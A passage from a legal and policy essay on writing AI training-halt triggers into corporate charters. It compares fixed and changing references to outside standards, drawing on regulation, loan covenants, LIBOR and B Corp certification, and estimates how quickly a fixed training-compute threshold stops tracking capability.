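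An as-amended clause could fail in the same way. The sample clause follows "the Critical cybersecurity threshold" through each new edition of the Framework. If a new edition adds a threshold for AI systems that improve themselves, the clause will not cover it, because the charter mentions only cybersecurity. If a new edition replaces "Critical" with a numbered scale, the company and its stockholders may disagree about which number matches the old threshold. The drafter could avoid both problems by referring to any threshold at which the Framework calls for a halt, but the Framework's publisher would then control which dangers count as well as how severe they must be.

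These liability clauses are weaker precedent for dynamic references generally than their decades of use suggest. Section 102(d) excludes limits on directors' liability from the provisions that may depend on outside facts, so the clauses cannot get their validity from that section. Section 394 is a better explanation for their validity, but it does not support a charter that follows a developer's framework or a California statute.

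### Why federal agencies must cite a dated edition

US federal agencies often write rules that require companies to meet a private body's technical standard, and they cite the standard rather than reprint it. The Code of Federal Regulations makes these references static by limiting each one to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, and it adds that "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included". The agency must also give the publication's date and edition.

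Bremer defends this restriction in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*. A dated citation tells people what the law requires at any given time. It also makes the agency judge each new edition for itself, since revisions can make a good standard worse. If a rule followed a private standard automatically, the standard's author would in effect exercise the agency's power, and the public would lose its right to comment on changes to the rule.

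The drawback is that rules go out of date. In research for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, Bremer counted more than 9,500 references to standards in federal regulations. The Conference adopted a recommendation on the subject in December 2011. Updating a reference normally requires a new round of public notice and comment, and agencies often have more urgent things to do. When Bremer wrote, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Manufacturers build to the newest standard, so a company may be unable to buy equipment that meets the old one, and the newer equipment is probably safer.

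Agencies have found ways around this. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as effective. OSHA may record a minor violation with no direct effect on safety, though the employer still bears the stigma. Other agencies don't enforce the old rule against a company that meets the new standard. In 1979 the Office of the Federal Register complained that agencies were enforcing later editions while their published rules still cited earlier ones, and it favored withdrawing all existing approvals so that agencies would have to apply again.

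These workarounds depend on an enforcer who can choose to be lenient, and a charter has none. A board that ignores an outdated threshold because it now seems too strict breaches the charter, and any stockholder can sue. The workarounds also only excuse people who meet a newer standard instead of the old one. They don't let an agency punish someone for meeting an old standard that has become too weak. Even if a charter copied the agencies' methods, the company could still fail to halt when it should, which is the more dangerous error.

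Congress wrote a special procedure for toys that updates the federal rule automatically but lets a public agency reject a revision. When the standards body ASTM International revises its toy safety standard, the revision becomes federal law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides within the first 90 days that the revision does not improve safety.

### An "as amended" clause that survived on a narrow reading

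Courts sometimes uphold a dynamic reference by reading it narrowly. In 2021, Minnesota's pollution agency adopted California's emission standards for new cars, "as amended". Federal law lets states choose between the national standards and California's, but a state that chooses California's must keep its own identical to them. Minnesota's car dealers objected that California officials could now impose any rule they liked on Minnesota.

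In *Minnesota Automobile Dealers Association v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency* (Segal, 2023), the court agreed that the clause could be an improper delegation of power if read broadly, so it looked for a narrower reading. The agency had explained, while preparing the rule, that the clause would bring in only "minor housekeeping updates". The court found the clause ambiguous, deferred to this explanation and upheld the rule. Any major change would need a new rulemaking in Minnesota, even if California made it in one of the sections the Minnesota rule cites. The court declined to say what would count as major.

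The court departed from the normal meaning of "as amended" partly because it deferred to a public agency. A board explaining its own charter would get no such deference. A company could perhaps achieve something similar by describing the clause's limits in the proxy statement stockholders read before voting on it.

If a Delaware court did read an as-amended clause this way, the clause would incorporate corrections and renumbering but not a change to the threshold itself. Management could then no longer cancel a halt by rewriting its framework. But the clause would also exclude every change that keeps a definition useful, so for most purposes it would be a static reference even though it says "as amended".

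Segal relied on *Printy*, a 1984 decision in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a state loan program for small businesses that used the federal definition of a small business, "as amended from time to time". The court did so mainly because the definition only settled who could apply, while a state agency still decided who got a loan. Under a halt trigger, the duty to stop follows automatically once a model reaches the threshold, so whoever defines the threshold has much more power over the result than the federal officials had over Minnesota's loans.

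### Delegating power to private bodies

American courts are more suspicious when the outside author is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set binding hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over their competitors' business. Congress then passed a new law under which local boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

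The latest case in this line is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private nonprofit company to forecast the fund's costs, and those forecasts help determine what the telephone companies pay. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the forecasts stand. A lower court had ruled against the scheme, partly because of the private company's role. The Supreme Court upheld it six to three, reasoning that the company only advises and the commission keeps the final say. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, doubted that a separate rule against delegation to private bodies exists.

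The Constitution's limits on delegation apply to governments, so they would not invalidate a clause in a private company's charter. But the N-able decision drew on those limits, and they help show where a trigger is vulnerable. Under the determination clause, a private Evaluator decides whether a model meets the criterion, and nobody has to approve the finding. To copy the arrangement in *Consumers' Research*, the charter would have to let the board overrule the Evaluator, which would defeat the trigger's purpose because the board runs the company that would have to stop training. The Federal Communications Commission can supervise its forecaster because the Commission does not pay into the fund.

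### The case for and against following someone else's law

*Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf 2008) considers lawmakers who tie their own law to another jurisdiction's, so that it changes whenever the other does. Dorf finds the practice widespread and sees three advantages: it saves the work of making law, it can produce better rules, and it can solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but nobody wants to act alone. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin 2015) discusses one American example, the Lacey Act, which makes it a crime to import wildlife taken in violation of another country's law.

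All three apply to halt triggers. A company with an as-amended clause doesn't need a stockholder vote for each new edition, and the specialists who revise a framework probably know more about AI risks than the stockholders do. The collective benefit could be the largest, but it depends on several developers adopting as-amended clauses tied to the same framework. A stricter edition would then bind all of them on the same day, and none would fall behind its rivals by tightening its own trigger first.

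But dynamic incorporation gives lawmaking power to someone else. *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* argues that the harder this arrangement is to revoke, the closer it comes to giving up sovereignty, which in a democracy means that voters lose some control over their own laws.

### What changes when stockholders consent

Stockholders arguably agree to a charter in a way that citizens never agree to a statute, since they choose to buy the shares and can sell them. An early case on a corporate charter gives this argument some support. In 1901 Massachusetts chartered a street railway, subject to all general laws "now or hereafter in force" on street railways. One of those laws required it to carry school pupils for half the usual five-cent fare, although the company offered to prove that each passenger cost it 3.86 cents. In *Interstate Consolidated Street Railway v. Massachusetts* (1907),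 Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the company had consented to exist on these terms and could not complain. Because the fare law's force came from the charter, it would have bound the company even if the law had been unconstitutional, and the charter's general reference to other laws was as effective as a specific one.

On that reasoning, a safety framework needs no legal force of its own to bind a company whose charter adopts it. But the half-fare law was already in force when the railway took its charter, so the case did not test the word "hereafter". Holmes added, speaking only for himself, that it was unsafe to decide the case on the company's acceptance alone.

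Consent answers some objections to delegation better than others. It mostly answers the objection about loss of democratic control, because a company that limits its own training takes no power from voters. A halt trigger is partly meant to protect the public, who have no vote on the charter or the Framework, but they would have no say over the company's training without the trigger either.

The objection in *Carter Coal* also loses some of its force, because a company that ties itself to a rival's framework chose to, unlike the smaller coal producers. But the conflict of interest remains, since the rival could tighten its framework when only the company tied to it has a model near the threshold. Stockholders may have accepted that risk when they approved the clause, but a court or an investor would want evidence that they understood it.

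Consent is a much weaker answer to Bremer's point that each edition needs its own judgment. Stockholders who approve an as-amended clause have read one edition and agreed to let someone else write the next ones, but they have not agreed to what those editions will contain. At a company whose founders hold 50.1% of the votes, the other stockholders may not have agreed even to let someone else write them. They can sell their shares, but selling does not change the threshold.

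Stockholders' consent also cannot remove the vote that section 242 requires. If a new edition of the Framework counts as a change to the charter, stockholders must vote on it, no matter how many of them approved the words "as amended".

Dorf's point about revocation is the hardest to deal with, because a halt trigger is only credible if it is hard to repeal. With a dynamic reference, a high bar for repeal also makes it harder to stop following the outside text if its new editions are bad. A company can more safely follow such a text if an ordinary majority can end the arrangement, so a company that wants a trigger almost nobody can repeal has a strong reason to fix the reference to one edition first.

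## What loan agreements and other long contracts show about fixing or following a standard

Lenders and borrowers have had to choose between fixed and changing outside standards for decades, and researchers have compared their choices across thousands of contracts. A business loan usually includes covenants, which are promises to keep certain financial measures within limits, such as debt below three times annual earnings. American companies calculate debt and earnings under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes and keeps revising. The FASB issued an average of 16.7 changes a year between 2009 and 2018, according to Zhu (2020), in *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency*.

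A "frozen GAAP" clause is a static reference to the accounting rules in force on the day the loan closed, while a "floating GAAP" clause is a dynamic reference that follows the rules as FASB changes them. Many newer agreements follow the changes but let either side ask to keep the old rules, which Zhu calls frozen-on-request.

### How a rule change can put a healthy borrower in breach

Suppose a chain of shops earns $100 million a year after paying rent, and its only liability is a $250 million bank loan. The loan agreement limits total liabilities to three times annual earnings. The chain's liabilities are 2.5 times its earnings, so it complies.

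The chain rents its shops for $20 million a year, with eight years left to run. Until 2019, companies could leave most such rental agreements, called operating leases, off the balance sheet and describe them in the notes. A new standard, ASC 842, then required them to record a liability for nearly all leases longer than twelve months, equal to the present value of the future payments. At a discount rate of 5%, eight annual payments of $20 million are worth about $129 million today. The chain's liabilities rise to $379 million and its ratio to 3.8. Its earnings stay the same, because the new standard doesn't change how it reports rent as an expense.

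Under a floating clause the chain is now in breach, although it has the same shops, rent and cash as before. This breach is the loan equivalent of a false halt, and a frozen clause would avoid it because the chain's ratio would still be 2.5.

But the old rule required a company to record a lease as a liability only if the lease met certain tests, such as running for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, so companies wrote leases that fell just short. In 2015, listed companies owed $472 billion over the next four years on operating leases, which they did not have to record, and $26 billion on the leases they did, according to Li, Sun and Tseng (2023), in *Lenders' Liability Recognition Preference*. A frozen clause keeps a loophole like this open for the life of the loan. An AI company with the fixed-number clause could similarly plan a training run to stop just below 10^26 operations.

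Moss Adams' *How Will the New Lease Accounting Standard Impact Loan Covenants?* gives some of the reasons FASB didn't expect the lease standard to cause many breaches. Many agreements already had frozen or partly frozen clauses. The standard also classified the new liabilities as operating liabilities rather than debt, so a covenant that limited only "debt" might not count them. The shop chain's covenant is vulnerable because it limits all liabilities. A small difference in a covenant's wording can therefore matter as much as the choice between frozen and floating rules.

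### What lenders charge for a definition that can change

*The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts* (Beatty, Ramesh and Weber, 2002) estimates how much these clauses affect interest rates. Accounting changes are voluntary when the borrower switches from one permitted method to another, and mandatory when the rule-maker requires a new method. Lenders charged 0.84 percentage points less when the covenant calculations excluded voluntary changes, and 0.71 points less when they excluded mandatory ones. On a $100 million loan, those differences would save the borrower $840,000 and $710,000 a year.

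The study adjusted for borrowers and lenders choosing their own clauses, and for other influences on loan prices. It interprets the higher rate as what borrowers pay to keep some flexibility, which may help them avoid a breach, and to avoid keeping a second set of accounts under the old rules.

Voluntary changes resemble a company rewriting its own safety framework, and mandatory changes resemble an outsider revising an external standard. The two figures are close, so lenders apparently wanted compensation for a changing definition even when an impartial rule-maker, rather than the borrower, controlled the changes.

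The lower rate doesn't prove that frozen definitions are more accurate, though. Zhu points out that lenders would accept a lower rate in return for more frequent chances to intervene, whether or not those interventions were justified.

### Which clauses borrowers and lenders choose

The largest early study of these choices is *Contracting on GAAP Changes* (Christensen and Nikolaev, 2017). Christensen and Nikolaev classified some agreements by hand, used the results to build an automated search, and applied it to 16,655 credit agreements signed by publicly listed American companies between 1994 and 2012. Over that period, the parties increasingly excluded later accounting changes from their covenants.

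Christensen and Nikolaev give one reason to include later changes to the rules. The parties to a contract can adjust today's rules to suit both sides, but they can't anticipate new kinds of transactions or new ways of doing business. A rule-maker can respond to these after the contract is signed. Consistent with this, borrowers with more uncertain prospects chose floating rules more often, but they also moved away from them faster than other borrowers did. The general move away from floating rules coincided with a shift in the rule-makers' priorities toward information relevant to investors and toward international harmonization. Christensen and Nikolaev see this shift as a partial explanation, so some parties may have stopped following the standard because its author had begun to write it for other purposes.

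Researchers disagree about the evidence on uncertainty, which matters for AI because new methods appear constantly. Zhu notes that Darrough and Deng (2017) expected companies facing uncertainty, such as those in high technology, to prefer frozen rules. A borrower that fears a surprise breach may take bigger risks or cut investment beforehand, and frozen rules remove one source of surprise.

Most studies, including the main results of Christensen and Nikolaev, count frozen-on-request clauses as frozen. Zhu counted them separately in a sample of 18,923 contracts and found that their share rose from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017. Much of the apparent move toward static references was therefore probably a move toward dynamic references with a right to refuse.

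Borrowers generally prefer floating rules because they then need only one set of accounts, and larger borrowers with better credit ratings are more likely to get them. Lenders prefer frozen-on-request clauses, which appeared in 701 of 946 loans in which Bank of America was a lead arranger. Plain frozen rules were more common among borrowers that pledged collateral, perhaps because the lender relied less on the covenants.

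### Whether a right to refuse changes makes covenants more accurate

A revised rule can measure a borrower's condition better or worse than the old one, and Zhu gives an example of each. One FASB rule made companies report liabilities that they had previously kept in separate entities, which gave lenders more complete information. Another replaced the steady write-down of goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business, with a yearly test that managers could manipulate.

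Zhu counted a reported breach as a false alarm if the borrower's shares had outperformed in that quarter and the one before. Only 163 of 10,503 observations were false alarms. Loans with frozen-on-request clauses were about a fifth less likely to produce a false alarm than loans with either frozen or floating rules.

To test for missed warnings, Zhu took 1,322 loans whose borrowers' share prices had fallen sharply and counted the months until the first breach, or until the loan or the data ended. Frozen-on-request clauses shortened this period by about 25% compared with floating rules and 15% compared with frozen ones. Share prices are only a rough guide to whether a company can repay its debts, but a test of false alarms using bond prices gave similar results. The published version, *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu, 2024), also finds fewer errors of both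 kinds under frozen-on-request clauses.

The advantage depended on both sides wanting the same thing. Zhu found no significant reduction in false alarms during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when banks reportedly had reasons to push borrowers into breach and get better terms for themselves. Zhu also expects a borrower to refuse any change that would tighten its covenants, even if the new rule is more accurate.

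That is a serious problem for copying the arrangement into a charter. In a loan, the lender has its own money at stake and can object when a change makes the covenant too lax. If a charter let the company's board refuse new editions of a framework, the board could refuse the stricter editions and accept the looser ones. The clause would need someone other than the board who has a reason to object.

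### What happened when the lease standard arrived

The new lease accounting standard tested these clauses because FASB published it in 2016 but gave listed companies until 2019 to apply it. Li and colleagues examined 7,058 debt contracts from 2014 to 2020 and found that in 40% of them, the parties refused to adopt the standard. Only 27% of the contracts counted all long-term leases as liabilities, and lenders became less likely to count them that way after FASB released the standard.

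Some parties froze only the rule they were worried about. Zhu quotes a 2016 loan agreement between AT&T and JPMorgan Chase that classifies leases under the rules in effect on the signing date and excludes ASC 842 by name. A drafter can be this precise only when the coming change is already public.

Lenders' objections were largely practical. In 2013 the American Bankers Association told FASB that most existing covenants would need changes, which meant contacting customers, explaining the reason, hiring lawyers and collecting signatures. Some customers might also use the occasion to reopen other terms. Li and colleagues infer that lenders don't usually make accounting definitions a priority. The main exception was lenders whose other clients had committed accounting fraud. They were more likely to write a stricter definition that counted all leases, apparently because of that experience.

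A more favorable explanation for ignoring the new liabilities is that lenders already had the information they needed. Gordon, Wang and Zhao found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that companies' yearly lease expenses explained nearly all the effect of leases on loan interest rates, and that adding the newly recorded liabilities didn't improve the prediction. More than 90% of the contracts they studied excluded operating leases from debt. The parties to these contracts used the official accounts but wrote their own definition of debt where the official one didn't suit them.

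The revision still changed companies' behavior. Ferreira, Landsman and Rountree (2026), in *Capital Structure Effects Associated with the New Lease Accounting Standard*, found that affected companies cut their other debt by 7% to 10% relative to unaffected ones. The cuts were concentrated among companies whose contracts were less likely to use a fixed set of rules. An earlier version of the Gordon study, *Mandatory Accounting Rules and Private Contract Solutions* (2022), found that companies with large lease obligations were more likely to renegotiate their loans to add or update a frozen clause. So borrowers with floating rules either changed their finances to fit the new measure or renegotiated to avoid it.

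### When the outside standard disappears

The end of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, shows what can happen when a standard is no longer published. A panel of large banks submitted estimates of what they would pay to borrow from other banks, and an administrator used the estimates to publish interest rates each working day. Under a loan agreement, a borrower might pay LIBOR plus two percentage points. The borrower's rate changed with LIBOR, so the agreement depended on the banks continuing to submit estimates.

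After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators uncovered attempts to manipulate LIBOR. The banks were also making too few of the loans LIBOR was meant to measure, so they often submitted estimates based on their own judgment instead of actual prices. Some wanted to leave the panel. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said the regulator had worked hard to keep them there and couldn't guarantee that LIBOR would exist after 2021. The most widely used US dollar LIBOR rates ended on June 30, 2023.

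Companies and lenders kept using LIBOR in contracts despite the warnings. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), which the Federal Reserve convened to find a replacement, estimated that exposure to the dollar rate rose from $199 trillion at the end of 2016 to $223 trillion at the end of 2020. ARRC's *Progress Report* (2021) calculated that contracts worth $74 trillion would still be running after June 2023. Most were derivatives, whose parties could adopt a replacement by signing up to a standard industry protocol. Another $1.9 trillion was in bonds and securitizations, many of which might have no effective way to switch.

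These figures are amounts of money, and the number of contracts without a workable fallback is much less certain. Congress's findings in the U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)* chapter say only that "a significant number" lacked a clearly defined or practicable replacement. Some contracts had no fallback, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal LIBOR Transition Legislation* (2022) explains that others had one that itself required a LIBOR-based rate. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* warns that some variable rates could have turned into fixed ones. A dynamic reference would then have accidentally become a static one, set at the last rate that applied.

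Congress passed a law in March 2022 to supply the missing term. If a contract had no fallback, or had one that named neither a replacement rate nor a person to choose one, the law inserted a rate selected by the Federal Reserve. It also protected people from lawsuits over switching to that rate. An earlier stand-alone bill had passed the House by 415 votes to 9, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. Even with this help, ARRC (2023) reports that the private sector spent billions of dollars and millions of hours on the transition.

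Congress acted because LIBOR's failure threatened a large part of the financial system. It would have little reason to intervene over one company's charter, so a halt trigger would need its own fallback. A borrower whose interest rate disappears still owes the money, and the parties have to settle on some rate, whereas a company whose halt trigger loses its standard may keep training. The determination clause is especially vulnerable because the Evaluator could close, lose its funding or stop doing this kind of work.

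### Third-party standards for benefit corporations

Corporate law also uses outside standards. Many US states have statutes, based on the same model law, that require benefit corporations to publish a yearly report assessing their social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. The company chooses the standard and can switch to another if it explains why. This keeps the report current, but it also lets a company that is doing badly look for an easier standard.

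Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law lets a public benefit corporation's charter or bylaws require it to use a third-party standard, or obtain periodic third-party certification, in connection with its public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so either could adopt such a provision.

This gives dynamic references some support that the *Seavitt* decision didn't discuss. Periodic certification normally requires a company to meet the certifier's current standard, since few certifiers will keep testing companies against an edition they have replaced. So the legislature seems to have accepted that a charter obligation could depend on a private body's changing criteria. But section 366 covers how a company pursues its public benefit and how it shows that it has done so, and a court might not extend it to a provision that stops the company's main business.

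B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies as "B Corps", recently made a major change to its certification standards. Its old test required at least 80 points on an overall assessment, so a company could make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. In April 2025 B Lab published new standards that replace the total score with minimum requirements in each of seven areas, including climate action, human rights and fair work. A company that had comfortably passed the old test could fail the new one because of a single weak area.

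If a charter had required the company to "maintain B Corp certification", B Lab's decision would have changed the company's obligation without a stockholder vote. If it had required "80 points on B Lab's assessment", the obligation would have stayed the same, but the company would eventually have had to find someone else to calculate a score that B Lab no longer used for certification. Even a fixed standard can therefore depend on an institution that still applies it, if applying it takes specialist work.

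The B Lab case is weak evidence about how companies behave under pressure, because certification is usually voluntary. A company that dislikes the new standards can give up its certification and keep operating.

### Where the comparison with a charter fails

The parties to a loan can fix a bad definition much more easily than a company can fix its charter. Luneva (2025) found that about 29% of loan contracts in a random sample of listed American companies had a financial covenant amended at least once, and that 43% of the amendments came when the borrower had broken no covenant. Lenders can also waive a breach. Sidley's *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026) describes covenants in private lending mainly as early warnings that prompt a conversation while the problem can still be fixed. A halt trigger, by contrast, has to stop the training, and no single stockholder can waive it on behalf of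 the others.

Even loans can be costly or difficult to renegotiate. Zhu reports amendment fees of up to 1% of the lenders' total commitment, and when many lenders share a loan, a major change can require all of them to agree. Bonds are probably a closer parallel to a charter, because their holders are scattered and rarely negotiate with the company. But most of the 89 bond agreements in a study described in Analysis Group's *Keeping covenants* gave no guidance on what to do if the accounting rules changed.

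In a loan agreement, a false alarm costs the borrower a fee or a higher interest rate, and a missed warning costs the lender part of its money, so the two sides can bargain over how much of each risk to accept. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023) found that the share of listed American companies reporting a covenant breach fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019. They attribute the fall mainly to a greater willingness to miss early signs of distress in exchange for fewer trivial breaches, which they trace largely to a change in the mix of listed companies. This may have been sensible for lenders, who would bear the losses themselves. If a company's stockholders made the same bargain over a halt trigger, much of the harm from a missed halt could fall on people who had no part in the bargain.

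FASB writes rules for the whole economy and has little stake in any one loan, so it has no reason to delay a lease standard because one chain of shops is close to its debt limit. By contrast, the banks on the LIBOR panel held contracts whose value depended on the rate they helped to set, and some tried to move it. A company whose charter follows its own safety framework would have an even stronger incentive to change the standard in its own favor.

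The studies of floating clauses therefore probably understate the risk of an as-amended clause tied to the company's own framework. A developer can set its own capability threshold wherever it likes. The nearest comparison is the extra interest that lenders charged for voluntary accounting changes, but those borrowers could choose only among methods that the accounting rules allowed.

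## How quickly a fixed training-compute figure stops tracking capability

Only a charter amendment can change a compute figure written into the charter, so neither management nor outside publishers can alter it. The downside of a fixed figure depends on how quickly it stops identifying dangerous models, and there is now enough evidence for a rough estimate.

### Why drafters like a compute figure

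A halt works best if it comes before the dangerous model exists, and training compute is one of the few measures available that early, because a developer has to budget for the chips before training. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of them about a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of such a run at about $70 million.

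Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or its data, so a stockholder who sued to enforce the clause could in principle get evidence from the provider. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. Cutting compute weakens a model as long as the developer's methods stay the same, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on one test without making it much weaker.

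Even then, compute is an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. Each of these links is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that pace, a company whose largest run used 2 × 10^25 operations would reach the limit in the fixed-number clause about a year later. Compute also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year as the year before. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2029.

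In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the growth of these counts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total spending on AI computing and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148).

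If that happens, the fixed-number clause will forbid a level of training compute that dozens of models have already exceeded, including models that nobody considers especially dangerous by then. The clause would cause false halts, which would give the company's stockholders a good reason to repeal it.

The forecast is hard to check because the large developers keep their compute figures secret, so any count for late 2026 relies on outsiders' guesses. Anthropic's recent disclosure, described below, suggests that these guesses have been too high for at least one company. The forecast also assumes that developers still divide their computing between large and small runs as they did before 2024, but they may now be using more of it for experiments.

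Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a fairly steady median of 14 to 16 models a year. In a charter, however, it would be a dynamic reference that the company's rivals control. A competitor's training run ten times larger than any before it would raise the company's own limit tenfold, and the company might not know, since the competitor has no duty to publish how much compute it used.

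### The same ability from fewer operations

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a fixed compute figure leads to missed halts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, so that the gap between the two predicts the score. This puts old and new models on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

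If the gain stays at sixfold a year, matching what 10^26 operations achieve today will take 10^26 divided by 6^t operations after t years. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. After three years, a company could therefore match the model the clause's drafters were worried about with less than half of one percent of the compute the clause allows.

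Other estimates are lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a 2024 estimate for language models of about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct check on their own data, which gave anything from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about ten, but they consider it unreliable. The table shows the operations needed to match a 10^26 run at each of these rates.

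| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 times (2024 estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times (2025 estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times (median of the direct check) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

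The estimated rates vary widely, but even at the lowest, the compute needed for a given capability falls by four fifths in three years. A charter can easily go unamended for longer. Cheaper chips add to the effect because gains in hardware and methods multiply. If methods become six times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, a result that cost $70 million would cost about $150,000 three years later.

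The sixfold figure is only a rough guide. It treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, and the ability to carry out a cyberattack may improve faster or slower than the average of 38 benchmarks. It also assumes the same rate for runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. A technique might cut the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^25 operations but by almost nothing at 10^20. The three-year figure of 4.6 × 10^23 is probably too low, because a run that small would miss some of the benefit.

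However, training efficiency may be improving faster than estimated. Estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute recent models used, and they understate the gain if those guesses are too high. AI systems have also taken over more of the work of finding better methods since the 2025 estimate was made.

### Anthropic's disclosure about its own models

The most direct evidence so far came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that some had used far less. The total includes the training that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

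If Anthropic had put the fixed-number clause in its charter in January 2026, it could still have trained most of that year's models. Some of them would have advanced the frontier, even though the clause was meant to stop the company short of it.

The clause might still have stopped the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" still allows for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and methods found since then get about three times as much from the same compute. In that case the clause would have blocked Fable 5.0, but only delayed the company by months, because by the end of the year it could have trained an equally capable model right at the limit. These figures are an outsider's guesses. Nesov had earlier estimated that some of the smaller Opus models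 also took 3 × 10^26, and cut that estimate to about a quarter because of the disclosure.

A company under such a clause would also plan around it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that this is because developers need much of their compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, but the size of one run no longer limits what a model can do.

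Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower their training-compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, Anthropic can train a more capable model than a typical rival can with the same number of operations. A drafter who copies a statute's threshold into a charter is using a figure set for the whole industry, which is too high for an unusually efficient company from the day of filing.

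### Which operations count

The fixed-number clause limits "any training run" without saying where a run begins and ends or which operations belong to it. This omission mattered less when pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took nearly all the compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute and developers repeated it many times on the same model. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act also include synthetic data and fine-tuning in the total.

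Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers to problems, has made the narrow count much harder to defend. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions. The high-effort version of o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77%, partly because it had more time to reason about each answer. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Using the same compute for more pretraining would barely have changed the scores.

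Compute for reinforcement learning was then growing about tenfold every three to five months. A company that counted only pretraining could leave out a stage that may soon use most of its compute. Counting all training compute fixes that problem, but it treats an operation spent on reinforcement learning as equal to one spent on pretraining, although the reinforcement learning operation may add far more capability.

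Developers can also do much of the computation behind a model outside its final training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. Developers also train models on text written by other models. Generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took a quarter of the pretraining budget. Separate reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, also need training.

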